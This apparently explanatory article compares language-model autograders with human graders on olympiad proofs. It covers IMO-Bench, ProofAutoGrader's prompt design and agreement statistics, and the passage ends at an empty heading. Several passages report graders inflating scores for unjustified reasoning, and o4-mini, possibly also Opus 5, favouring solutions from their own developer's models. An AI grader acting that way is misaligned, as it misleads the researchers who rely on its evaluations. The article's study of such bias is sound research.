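# How reliably language models grade long-form reasoning, compared with human graders

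## What an autograder is given and what it returns

An autograder is a language model instructed to grade a written solution, such as a mathematical proof or a legal analysis. These solutions are long and in ordinary language, so no simple program can compare them with an answer key. Most of the autograders that researchers have studied grade the work of other language models. Researchers give a model a set of problems, collect its candidate solutions and have the autograder mark them. They may want to compare models or to get a reward signal for training one. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) have the second use in mind in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*. Much of the research concerns mathematical olympiads, competitions in which school students write full proofs, partly because olympiads have an established way of marking.

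Many benchmarks, the standard problem sets on which developers test models, avoid grading by using problems whose answer is a number or a formula that can be compared with the known answer. Ma and colleagues give two reasons why this falls short. First, many problems have no final answer to compare. For example, one problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) is to prove that, for every large enough odd n, the digits of n^k written in base 2n are all greater than d, so the conclusion is already in the question. Second, a correct final answer can rest on broken reasoning.

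*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives an example of a correct answer with an incomplete proof. The problem asks for every strictly increasing function g that takes all real values and satisfies g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x. OpenAI's model o3 assumed that g is a straight line, g(x) = ax + b. Substituting gives b = 0 and a² = a + 20, so a is 5 or −4, and only 5 makes g increasing. The model concluded that g(x) = 5x is the only solution. This answer is right and would get full marks if checked only against an answer key. But the solution never rules out functions that are not straight lines, which is most of the work in this problem, so it would earn few points or none at an olympiad.

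How often a correct final answer comes with flawed reasoning depends on the model. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had people check the reasoning in solutions with correct final answers. Counting only answers with a valid proof lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by 8% and that of o3 by almost 30%, although the two had scored about the same on final answers alone.

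Having experts read the proofs is slow. For the same corpus, 13 judges spent four weeks marking 5,062 proofs correct or incorrect and writing a short justification for each. All were former contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or had reached the last stages of selection for it. Only about a tenth of the proofs had a second reader, and the work has to be repeated for every new model. An autograder is much cheaper. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) paid between $0.0016 and $0.162 per proof in May 2026, depending on the model. Proof assistants such as Lean, which check proofs written in a formal language, offer firmer guarantees, but Grayzel expects people to keep grading most proofs in ordinary language until formal tools cover the breadth of research mathematics.

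### Checking an answer and grading a proof

The DeepMind paper introduced IMO-Bench, a suite of three datasets published in November 2025. IMO-AnswerBench has 400 olympiad problems with short answers, which experts altered so that models could not rely on memory. IMO-ProofBench has 60 problems that require a full proof, 30 basic and 30 advanced, and the advanced ones go up to the hardest level of the IMO. IMO-GradingBench tests grading with 1,000 model-written solutions to the advanced problems, each with a human expert's grade.

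Luong and colleagues grade short answers with AnswerAutoGrader, which is Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt they wrote. The model receives the problem, the candidate solution, the correct answer and an instruction not to grade the reasoning. It extracts the final answer, decides whether it is mathematically equivalent to the correct one, and returns "Correct" or "Incorrect". It gives no partial credit and marks a solution wrong if it can't find a clear answer. The main difficulty is that equivalent answers can be written differently. For example, the model has to match "all real numbers except −4" with (−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞). The dataset's builders had also reworded problems to make comparison easier, for example by asking for the sum of a sequence instead of the whole sequence. The autograder and the human graders agreed on 791 of 800 answers (98.9%). Eight of the nine mismatches were right answers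 that the autograder marked wrong.

A proof has no such key. Its conclusion is usually given in the question or easy to guess, so the grade depends on whether each step follows from the ones before. Whether a claim has enough justification is partly a matter of judgement. Luong and colleagues built an autograder for proofs, but they kept human grades as their main results and advised others to use the tool alongside human checking. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) also treated proofs differently from short answers in *MathArena*, a benchmark that tests models on competitions soon after the problems come out. They check short answers with a rule-based program and a language model, and review any disagreements between the two by hand. They give proofs to two human judges because they considered automated grading insufficient.

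### The scale from 0 to 7

Olympiad graders traditionally mark each problem out of 7. In *Guidance for problem captains*, a manual for people who write olympiad marking schemes, Chen (2025) explains that a score of 5 to 7 means the contestant essentially solved the problem, and a score of 0 to 2 means they did not. Scores of 3 and 4 are rare, and tend to appear when a grader cannot tell whether the contestant essentially solved the problem, or when the problem has two parts. Graders use the scale this way so that a contestant's total is roughly seven times the number of problems solved, and nobody uses partial credit to overtake a rival who solved more.

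Marking schemes often don't simply add up points for each part, because they are designed to keep scores out of the middle of the range. Chen describes problems in two halves where either half alone earns 2 points and both together earn 7, which graders write as "2 + 2 = 7". Several opening observations may be worth a point each but no more than 2 in total. Graders can also deduct a point when an otherwise full solution omits a step, yet give no point for that step in a failed attempt. However, in *Against exploitable rubrics*, a blog post written as vEnhance (2024), Chen complained that IMO schemes increasingly just add up the parts, which is more generous and puts more papers in the middle.

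Luong and colleagues restricted the autograder to four grades: correct (7), almost correct (6), partial (1) and incorrect (0). Their human experts could give any whole number from 0 to 7. Because some human grades fall between the four levels, even a perfect grader confined to them would show an average error of 3.9% on IMO-GradingBench. Grayzel, who used the same four levels and the same data, lists the restriction as a limitation and writes that humans often give 2 to 5 points. This seems to conflict with the claim that middling grades are rare. The discrepancy may arise partly because IMO-GradingBench was designed to hold roughly equal numbers of solutions in each category, so its mix of grades differs from a competition's.

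### ProofAutoGrader, step by step

The proof grader in IMO-Bench, ProofAutoGrader, is also a prompt for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompt assigns the model the role of an expert IMO grader with very high standards and supplies four things:

- the problem statement;
- a reference solution, which the model is to assume correct and to treat as one valid approach among others;
- a marking scheme for that problem, under the name "specific grading guidelines";
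- the candidate solution, described as a student's submission even when a model wrote it.

The prompt also contains the general scale, with conditions for each score. A solution can earn 7 even if it includes abandoned attempts, as long as it ends in a complete and correct proof. A 6 allows minor slips and small gaps, but not a missing proof of a major component. A solution earns 1 for partial progress only if the progress is substantial and the marking scheme explicitly mentions it. Any other solution gets 0, which generally includes those that only restate the problem or prove an unlisted result.

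The model must then work in a fixed order. It first reads the reference solution and the marking scheme, and picks out the key steps of a complete solution. It then goes through the candidate solution line by line, checking that each step is valid and noting every gap, unproved assumption and error. The instructions warn it to be careful of solutions that "pretend" to be correct. Next, it judges how much real progress the solution makes. Finally, it chooses a score by comparing what it found with the marking scheme and the general scale. If the two conflict, it follows the marking scheme, especially on partial credit.

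The autograder returns a written justification followed by a score of 7, 6, 1 or 0, placed between two fixed markers so that a program can extract it. By reading the justifications, Luong and colleagues could see that in individual cases the autograder had accepted a false inference or rejected an unexpected but nearly complete proof. Such errors partly cancel when averaged over many problems, and the average grades that ProofAutoGrader gave to 14 public models correlated closely with the human averages (0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones).

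Other researchers have since used the tool, with some caution. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026), a paper on solving competition problems with existing models, uses the supplied autograder prompt for most of its IMO-ProofBench scores and adds human grades for one full run each of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro.

### From chat judges to proof graders

The use of language models as graders began with chatbots. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 judge chat assistants' answers and found that it agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. They described three formats: choosing the better of two answers, scoring one answer alone, and scoring with a reference answer. GPT-4 was already weak at grading maths. In 20 trials on ten maths questions, it accepted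 a wrong answer 14 times. Prompting it to reason step by step cut that to 6, and giving it a reference answer cut it to 3. In one example, GPT-4 could solve the problem when asked separately, but the wrong answers it was judging misled it.

In *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025), four experts graded model-written solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Three models then graded the same solutions using the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of a finished evaluation. Two of them, OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, consistently awarded points for unjustified reasoning. The experts gave o3-mini's solutions an average total of 0.9 out of 42, while o3-mini gave them 19.5. The paper describes this as inflation by a factor of up to 22, but that ratio is high largely because the human score is so low. The gap of almost 19 points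 out of 42 is still large and is a better measure. The third grader, o4-mini, came much closer to the experts' scores but favoured solutions from OpenAI's own models, awarding them 41.3% more points.

*Proof or Bluff?* could not settle how well models grade in general, because it used only six problems and most models scored close to zero on them. Larger sets of expert-graded proofs followed within months. Dekoninck and colleagues published one in June 2025. In a later version of the paper they added GPT-5, which came out that August, and it matched the human verdict on 89.3% of 292 test proofs. They attributed the contrast with *Proof or Bluff?* to that paper's older grading models, its few problems and its harder task of awarding points instead of a pass or fail. In October Ma and colleagues released ProofBench, which is separate from DeepMind's IMO-ProofBench. It contains 435 solutions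 to 145 competition problems, and five experts graded the solutions from 0 to 7. IMO-GradingBench came out a month later.

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct USAMO 2025 solutions that should lower the score by a known number of points. On the resulting 48 solutions, none of the 20 models tested agreed with the human grades as closely as the two human annotators agreed with each other. Grayzel, whose graders reproduced human pass/fail decisions well, says that such tools approximate human grades and cannot certify that a proof is correct.

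Results from these studies are hard to compare without knowing what each grader was given. A model with a reference solution can check the candidate solution against it. In reference-free grading, the model has only the problem and the candidate solution, so it must find every error unaided. Ospanov and colleagues call these two extremes the "full" and "blind" settings. A marking scheme supplies a different kind of information, the local rules for how much each step is worth.

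| Study | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Grade returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov and colleagues | Yes | Yes, with an example evaluation | Points out of 7 |
| Dekoninck and colleagues | No, except in a side test | No | Correct or incorrect |
| Ma and colleagues | With and without | With and without | 0 to 7 |
| Luong and colleagues, ProofAutoGrader | Yes | Yes | 0, 1, 6 or 7 |
| Luong and colleagues, IMO-GradingBench | No | No | One of four labels |
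| Grayzel | Yes | No | 0, 1, 6 or 7 |
| Ospanov and colleagues | "Full" setting only | "Full" setting only | 0 to 7 |

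## The statistics of agreement between two graders

Studies of autograders also differ in whether they report a correlation, an average error in points or the share of matching verdicts, and the same autograder can look excellent on one of these measures and poor on another. In an invented example, a human grader gives four solutions 0, 1, 2 and 5 points out of 7, and an autograder gives them 2, 3, 4 and 7. The autograder gets the order and spacing right, but every grade is 2 points too high. In the formulas below, hᵢ is the human grade for solution i, aᵢ is the autograder's grade, n is the number of solutions, and h̄ and ā are the two graders' averages.

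### Correlation and rank correlation

Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of grades follow a straight line:

r = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √( Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² × Σ(aᵢ − ā)² )

The top of the fraction is large when solutions that are above average for one grader are also above average for the other. The bottom keeps the result between −1 and 1. In the example the averages are 2 and 4, so both graders' grades differ from their own average by −2, −1, 0 and 3, and r = 14/14 = 1. Subtracting the averages removes the 2 extra points. Stretching or squeezing the grades doesn't change the correlation either, so an autograder that gave 3, 3.2, 3.4 and 4 would also have a correlation of 1.

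If one grader gives every solution the same grade, the denominator is 0, so the correlation is undefined. This happened in *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), which had OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini mark German law exams on ten criteria. On at least one criterion, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same score to all 15 model-written solutions.

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, replaces each grade with its rank, gives tied solutions the average of their ranks, and applies Pearson's formula to the ranks. It equals 1 whenever the two graders put the solutions in the same order. If the autograder in the example gave grades of 0, 5, 6 and 7, ρ would still be 1, but Pearson's correlation would fall to 0.79. Spearman's correlation therefore suits grades that are ordered categories, where a step from 1 to 2 may not mean the same as a step from 5 to 6. However, ρ does not measure the size of the errors.

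Kendall's τ compares the solutions two at a time. Let C be the number of pairs that both graders put in the same order and D the number they put in opposite orders. Tₕ counts the pairs that only the human ties, and Tₐ those that only the autograder ties. The version that allows for ties is

τ-b = (C − D) / √( (C + D + Tₕ)(C + D + Tₐ) )

Without ties, a Kendall's τ of 0.6 means that the two graders rank 80% of pairs in the same order and 20% in the opposite order. Kendall's τ is usually lower than Spearman's ρ on the same data, so a τ from one paper isn't directly comparable to a ρ from another. Nagl and colleagues compared GPT-5.4-mini's ranking of 12 systems with the rankings of five other models and found ρ between 0.92 and 0.97 and τ between 0.79 and 0.85.

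Ties are common in proof grading because so many solutions get 0. Kendall's τ-b is undefined when either grader gives every solution the same score. Ma and colleagues calculate it separately for each problem, from only three solutions, and leave out the problems where it is undefined. A problem where the experts gave all three solutions 0 is therefore excluded, even if the autograder gave one of them a 7.

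### Errors in points

Mean absolute error is the average distance between the two grades, and bias is the average difference with its sign kept:

mean absolute error = Σ|aᵢ − hᵢ| / n

bias = Σ(aᵢ − hᵢ) / n

The bias and the mean absolute error are both 2 in the example, because every error is upwards. When errors go in both directions, they cancel in the bias, which can make a grader look better than it is. On 30 law exams written by people, Nagl and colleagues found a bias of −0.01 but a mean absolute error of 10.8 on a 100-point scale.

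Mean absolute error has a different weakness. Four errors of 1 point give the same average as one error of 4 points and three grades with no error. For this reason, Ma and colleagues and Ospanov and colleagues also report the root mean square error, which squares the errors, averages them, and takes the square root of the average. The root mean square error is 1 for the four small errors and 2 for the single large one.

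Exact agreement is the share of solutions with aᵢ = hᵢ, and within-one-point agreement is the share with |aᵢ − hᵢ| ≤ 1. Both are 0 in the example, and would also be 0 if every grade were off by 5 points. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025), a study of essay grading, allows one point of difference partly because the human assessors were often inconsistent by that much. On the olympiad scale, though, some studies put the pass mark between 5 and 6, so a one-point difference can change whether a solution passes.

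Even when both graders are human, how closely they appear to agree depends on the statistic used. On the 48 flawed proofs that Ospanov and colleagues built, the two human annotators' grades had a Pearson correlation of 0.89, were within a point of each other on 85% of proofs, and matched exactly on 58%.

### Quadratic weighted kappa

Exact agreement counts every mismatch equally. It can also be high by luck, if both graders give most solutions the same grade. Quadratic weighted kappa deals with both problems by comparing the squared errors with those that chance would produce:

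κ(weighted) = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (N − 1)²

Here i and j stand for possible grades, and N is the number of possible grades (8 on a scale from 0 to 7). Oᵢⱼ is the number of solutions that got i from the human and j from the autograder. Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if the autograder's grades were shuffled at random among the solutions. It equals the number of i's the human gave times the number of j's the autograder gave, divided by n, the total number of solutions.

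In the example each squared difference is 4, so the observed total is 16. Pairing every human grade with every autograder grade gives 16 pairs with an average squared difference of 11, so the expected total for four solutions is 44. The (N − 1)² cancels, and weighted kappa is 1 − 16/44, or about 0.64. A little algebra shows where the rest of the agreement went:

κ(weighted) = 2 × covariance / ( variance of h + variance of a + (h̄ − ā)² )

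The covariance and both variances are 3.5 here, so weighted kappa is 7/11. Without the 2-point shift, the last term would be zero and weighted kappa would be 1. A difference in spread between the two graders also lowers weighted kappa, but neither the shift nor a difference in spread affects Pearson correlation.

Quadratic weighted kappa does not show whether an autograder lost agreement by being generous or by being erratic. It also assumes that the steps between grades are equal, which some critics consider wrong for human ratings, as *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa* (2015) notes. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026), another study of essay grading, adds that the squared penalty need not match what the grades mean. In proof grading, for example, raising a 5 to a 6 incurs a penalty of 1 and may turn a fail into a pass, while raising a 1 to a 3 incurs a penalty of 4 and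 leaves the proof a clear failure. The statistic is still standard in essay scoring, and Ospanov and colleagues borrow a minimum of 0.70 from that field.

### Pass and fail

Often the user only needs to know whether a proof is acceptable. Suppose that humans pass 30 of 100 proofs, and that the autograder passes 27 of those and 11 of the other 70:

| | Autograder passes | Autograder fails | Total |
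|---|---|---|---|
| Humans pass | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Humans fail | 11 | 59 | 70 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

The false acceptance rate is the share of proofs failed by human graders that the autograder passes, here 11/70, or about 16%. The false rejection rate is the share of proofs passed by human graders that the autograder fails, here 3/30, or 10%. The chance that an accepted proof is flawed depends on both rates and on the share of proofs that were good to begin with. This autograder accepts 38 proofs, of which 11, or 29%, are flawed.

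The two graders agree on 27 + 59 = 86 proofs, but a program that failed every proof without reading it would still agree with the humans on 70. Grayzel includes this fail-everything baseline in the main results. It scores 65.9% on the 1,000 solutions of IMO-GradingBench, 71.5% on a sample of 200 of them, and 78.4% on ProofBench, where experts passed a smaller share of solutions.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

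κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement. Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader passes a proof. In the example, both graders would pass a proof by chance with probability 0.30 × 0.38 = 0.114 and both fail it with probability 0.70 × 0.62 = 0.434. Pₑ is therefore 0.548, and κ = (0.86 − 0.548)/(1 − 0.548), or about 0.69. For the fail-everything program, Pₒ and Pₑ are both 0.70, so κ is 0.

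Raw agreement can stay steady while a grader gets worse at recognizing correct solutions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of Grayzel's graders, matched the human verdict on 87.3% of IMO-GradingBench and 87.8% of ProofBench, but its kappa fell from 0.72 to 0.61 and its false rejection rate roughly doubled, from 19% to 39%. Raw agreement held up because only 22% of the ProofBench solutions were passes, compared with 34% on IMO-GradingBench, so a given false rejection rate lowered agreement less.

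Kappa treats the two graders alike, so it does not distinguish false acceptances from false rejections. If the humans and the autograder in the table swapped places, kappa would still be 0.69, but the false acceptance rate would be 5% and the false rejection rate 29%. That difference matters a great deal to anyone using the autograder to certify proofs.

### How the mix of grades moves the numbers

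Now keep the autograder's error rates exactly as they are in the table, and change only the share of proofs that deserve to pass:

| Humans pass | Raw agreement | Fail-everything agreement | Kappa | Flawed share of accepted proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87% | 50% | 0.74 | 15% |
| 30% | 86% | 70% | 0.69 | 29% |
| 5% | 85% | 95% | 0.31 | 77% |

Raw agreement hardly changes, but kappa drops by more than half. In the last row, the program that reads nothing has higher raw agreement than the autograder. The same grader would go from "substantial" to "fair" under common verbal labels, which *Beyond Holistic Scores* applies to weighted kappa. Statisticians call the extreme version of this pattern the kappa paradox. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) explains that when nearly all grades are the same, chance agreement comes close to observed agreement, and a handful of solutions can swing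 kappa widely, even below zero.

Kappa can also be well below raw agreement when grades are balanced. If there are only two possible verdicts and each grader gives each one half the time, 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.60. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a study with almost the same figures, 80% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59, and attributes the difference to one rating dominating.

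Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend avoiding the problem by averaging the two success rates:

balanced accuracy = 1 − (false acceptance rate + false rejection rate) / 2

Balanced accuracy is 0.87 in every row of the table. It equals (1 + J)/2, where J is Youden's J, or 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. If two models' true pass rates differ by 10 points, an autograder with J = 0.74, as here, will on average show a difference of 7.4 points.

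In one example from Collot and colleagues, two graders look for rule violations in a set where 8.3% of responses contain one. Grader A catches 76% of violations and clears 85% of harmless responses. Grader B catches 57% and clears 92%. B has higher raw agreement (90% to 85%), but A has higher balanced accuracy (0.81 to 0.75). They call A the better grader, which is fair if the aim is to compare how often models break the rules. But balanced accuracy gives both kinds of error the same weight, which may not suit someone who will build on every accepted proof.

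The spread of grades also affects correlation. Suppose humans give four solutions 3, 3, 4 and 4, and the autograder gives 2, 4, 3 and 5. The mean absolute error is 1, and the Pearson correlation is 0.45. If the human grades are instead 1, 1, 6 and 6, and the autograder gives 0, 2, 5 and 7, the mean absolute error is still 1, but the correlation is 0.93. For errors of the same size, a test set of clear successes and clear failures therefore produces a higher correlation than one full of borderline cases.

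Mean absolute error also depends on the mix of proofs being graded. The best autograder that Ma and colleagues built had an error of 0.93 points on ProofBench. The same autograder had an error of 0.43 on proofs by two weaker models. Experts had given about 70% of these proofs a 0, and the error was lower because most of them were easy to grade.

### How the pass mark and the permitted grades move them

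In the first example, the human grades were 0, 1, 2 and 5, and the autograder grades were 2, 3, 4 and 7. Changing the pass mark changes both agreement and kappa, even though the grades stay the same. With a pass mark of 5, both graders pass only the last solution, so agreement is 100% and kappa is 1. With a pass mark of 6, the humans pass nothing and the autograder still passes the last solution, so agreement is 75% and kappa is 0. With a pass mark of 3, the humans pass only the last solution and the autograder passes the last three, so agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.2.

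A fixed pass mark can also make strict and lenient graders look further apart than their rankings do. Nagl and colleagues had six models grade the same law exams taken by 12 AI systems, with a pass mark of 50 out of 100. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 58% of the exams and Qwen3.5-397B passed 88%, although both ranked the systems in nearly the same order as the main grader.

Agreement also depends on which grades an autograder is allowed to give. Suppose one judges every solution exactly as the humans do but can only give 0, 1, 6 or 7, as in several of the studies above. If the humans grade four solutions 0, 1, 2 and 5, it has to round these to the nearest grades allowed, which are 0, 1, 1 and 6. Exact agreement is then 50%, the mean absolute error is 0.5 and the Pearson correlation is 0.97. If the pass mark is 6, rounding the 5 up to 6 is also a false acceptance.

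This accounts for many of the apparent errors in Grayzel's results. Three models graded all of IMO-GradingBench, and a solution passed only if all three passed it. Of the 45 solutions that passed but that humans had failed, 32 had a human grade of 4 or 5, which the models could not give. Some of those may still be real mistakes, since a model could have given a 1 instead. Because so many of the false acceptances were near misses, the false acceptance rate still depends partly on the mix of grades. It stays the same when the share of passes changes, but it rises if more of the failures are near misses.

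Allowing fractional grades can also change the agreement figures. Ma and colleagues ran o3 five times on each proof. The median of the five grades was within one point of the expert's grade 77.7% of the time, compared with 69.7% for the mean, although the mean had the lower root mean square error. This is probably because means can fall between whole grades. For example, runs of 7, 7, 7, 4 and 4 have a median of 7 and a mean of 5.8, so if the expert gave 7, only the median is within one point.

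### Choosing a statistic

All of these figures take the human grades as the standard, and none can show whether that standard is a good one. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one model's ratings of 1,600 news summaries with those of three experts and five crowdworkers. The model's average correlation was 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with those of the others, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. Summaries differ from proofs, and the two groups worked under different procedures, but an agreement figure still means little without a description of the human graders.

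With that settled, the choice depends on the question:

| Question | Statistic |
|---|---|
| Are the solutions in the right order? | Spearman or Kendall |
| Would one fixed shift and rescaling make the grades match? | Pearson |
| How many points out is a grade on average? | Mean absolute error |
| Is the autograder generous or strict overall? | Bias |
| How often is the grade right, or nearly right? | Exact or within-one-point agreement |
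| Do the grades match better than chance, with large errors counting more? | Quadratic weighted kappa |
| Do the verdicts match better than chance? | Cohen's kappa, with both graders' pass rates |
| How often does a flawed proof pass, or a good one fail? | False acceptance and false rejection rates |
| How far can a user trust a pass? | Flawed share of accepted proofs, at the expected pass rate |

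The choice of statistic can change which grader looks best. On Grayzel's sample of 200 proofs, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B had the highest pass/fail agreement with the human grades, 87.5%, but the lowest Spearman correlation with them, 0.62. Claude Opus 4.7 had 85.5% agreement and the highest correlation, 0.72. The sample is too small to establish which of the two models is better on either measure.

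## Agreement on a model's average and agreement on a single solution

A correlation also depends on what counts as one data point. Researchers can compare two graders' grades for each solution (per-solution agreement) or their average grades for each model that wrote solutions (per-model agreement). The high correlations in IMO-Bench are per-model, and a per-solution test in the same paper gave much weaker results.

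### The two results in IMO-Bench

Luong and colleagues collected solutions to all 60 IMO-ProofBench problems from 14 public models, 840 solutions in total. Human experts and ProofAutoGrader each graded every solution. For each model, Luong and colleagues averaged the human grades and the ProofAutoGrader grades separately over the 30 basic problems and the 30 advanced ones. The correlations mentioned earlier, 0.96 (basic) and 0.93 (advanced), are Pearson correlations between the models' human averages and their ProofAutoGrader averages.

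Each of these correlations was calculated from only 14 pairs of numbers. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.93 from 14 pairs has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.79 to 0.98. The paper also compares the two kinds of grade on the advanced problems for 170 internal systems that Google DeepMind developed while preparing for the 2025 IMO. The correlation for those systems was 0.87, lower but still inside that interval.

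In the same paper, Luong and colleagues tested how well models grade individual solutions, using the 1,000 in IMO-GradingBench. They sorted the experts' grades into four categories: correct (7), almost (4 to 6), partial (1 to 3) and incorrect (0). The model had to name the category for each solution. The best of five models, o3, was right 54.0% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing.

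| Grading model | Right category | Mean absolute error, in points out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.3% | 2.1 |
| o4-mini (high reasoning) | 47.3% | 1.8 |
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) | 50.2% | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 52.5% | 1.4 |
| o3 | 54.0% | 1.4 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ProofAutoGrader used to reach its 0.96 correlation, came last in this test and chose the wrong category for more than half of the solutions.

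### Two explanations for the gap

Luong and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. First, averaging over 30 problems smooths out errors in individual grades. Second, ProofAutoGrader had a reference solution and grading guidelines, while the models in the grading test had neither. Both conditions changed at once, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

The statistic also changed. The four-way test counts a 6 in place of a 7 as fully wrong, but that error barely changes a correlation between averages. On the 840 public solutions, ProofAutoGrader most often confused the incorrect and partial categories, which are only one point apart on its scale.

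A later experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the missing information. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, used proof grading to test a system that improves AI agents by rewriting their code. As a baseline, they ran ProofAutoGrader, with reference solutions and guidelines, on all 1,000 solutions in IMO-GradingBench. Even with this information, it chose the right category only 56.1% of the time, with a mean absolute error of about 1.2 points. The increase from Gemini 2.5 Pro's 44.3% is due to the prompt and the added information only if the same model did the grading in both cases.

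Ospanov and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by having the same models grade the same 48 proofs with and without the extra material. The best quadratic weighted kappa was 0.53 without it and below 0.70 with it, compared with 0.76 between the two human annotators. The missing information therefore explains some of the gap in IMO-Bench, but averaging must explain much of the rest.

### How averaging raises a correlation

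A short calculation gives the size of the averaging effect. Suppose several models each solve the same n problems, and take each model's average human grade as its true average. Let s be the standard deviation of these true averages across models. Assume each autograder grade equals the human grade plus an error, where the errors have mean 0 and standard deviation e.

When n independent errors are averaged, their variance shrinks from e² to e²/n. The autograder's averages therefore have variance s² + e²/n. Their covariance with the human averages is s², because the errors are unrelated to the true averages. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

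r = s² / ( s × √(s² + e²/n) ) = s / √(s² + e²/n)

With an error of e = 2 points, the results are:

| Spread of true averages, s | Problems per model, n | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 30 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 points | 30 | 0.81 |
| 1.5 points | 1 | 0.60 |

An error of 2 points is, if anything, on the low side. Ospanov and colleagues tried three prompts with each of four models on their 48 proofs, supplying a reference solution and marking scheme. The root mean square error of a single grading ranged from 2.15 to 3.60 points, though these figures include any bias.

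The last row of the table somewhat overstates how much averaging raises the correlation. With n = 1, each data point is a single grade, and single grades usually vary more than averages do. If experts gave half the solutions 0 and half 7, the standard deviation of their grades would be 3.5 points, and an error of 2 points would give a per-solution correlation of 0.87. Averaging reduces both the spread of the true grades and the errors, and it raises the correlation because the errors shrink faster.

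In IMO-Bench, the experts' averages for the 14 models ranged from 11.9% to 89.0% of full marks on the basic problems and from 2.9% to 65.7% on the advanced ones. The standard deviations of these averages are 1.64 and 1.16 points per problem. With these values and e = 2, the formula gives correlations of 0.98 and 0.95, slightly above the reported 0.96 and 0.93. Matching the reported values would require an e of about 2.6 points on the basic problems and 2.5 on the advanced ones. So an autograder whose single grades are typically off by more than a third of the scale can still produce a correlation of 0.96 between averages.

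Much of the spread on the advanced problems comes from one model, Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold), which scored 65.7% while the next best scored 37.6%. Without that model, the standard deviation drops from 1.16 to 0.71 points, and the formula gives a correlation of 0.84 instead of 0.93 for the same size of error. A smaller spread could also explain the 0.87 for the internal systems, since a standard deviation of 0.8 points would be enough to produce it.

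The calculation assumes that the human averages are exact and that the autograder's errors are independent. Human graders also make errors, which lower the correlation further, so some of the error estimated above may be theirs. If the autograder misreads one marking scheme in the same way for every model, all the averages shift together and the correlation does not fall. But if it repeatedly misjudges one model's writing style, those errors do not cancel, however many problems there are.

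### Constant bias and bias that depends on the author

A constant bias leaves the correlation between averages unchanged, just as it does for single grades. Luong and colleagues report that ProofAutoGrader tends to overestimate scores. This doesn't affect the order of the models, but it does affect any claim about a model's absolute score, such as whether it has reached the gold-medal threshold. Averaging over more problems does not reduce the bias.

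A bias that differs between models is more harmful, because it can change their order. Suppose the autograder's bias varies from one model to the next with standard deviation d, independently of ability. The formula becomes

r = s / √(s² + d² + e²/n)

Only the last term shrinks as n grows. With s = 0.5, d = 0.5, e = 2 and 30 problems, the correlation is 0.63, and even an unlimited number of problems would raise it only to 0.71. If s is 1.5 and the other values stay the same, the correlation with 30 problems is 0.92. A test on models of very different ability can therefore produce a high correlation even when the autograder is biased for or against some of them.

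In *Proof or Bluff?*, for example, o4-mini gave higher scores to solutions from OpenAI's models. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* points to discrepancies between human and automatic scores in IMO-Bench for the Deep Think models and for a pipeline by Huang and Yang, but it found that blind expert scores and autograder scores were highly consistent for its own pipeline. One possible cause of the discrepancy for the Huang and Yang pipeline is that it uses the same model as ProofAutoGrader, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The pipeline returns a solution only after this model has passed it five times, so any remaining errors are likely to be ones that the model overlooks.

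A grader's bias may also grow with the ability of the model it grades, in which case the correlation hardly falls. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a benchmark on laboratory procedures in biology, compares two autograders, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, on the same 20 tasks. Opus 5 graded more generously, by an amount that varied between models. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average was 0.025 higher than Terra's for GLM 5.2 and 0.106 higher for Opus 5 itself. The two graders' averages for the nine models still correlate at 0.99.

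Two neighbouring pairs of models swapped places, and Opus 5's lead over the runner-up grew from 0.074 to 0.107. Opus 5 may have favoured its own solutions, or its lead may have grown because it was generally more generous to stronger models and was itself the strongest under both graders. The figures cannot distinguish these explanations. The comparison also included no human grades, so it does not show which autograder was more accurate.

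### Models of similar ability

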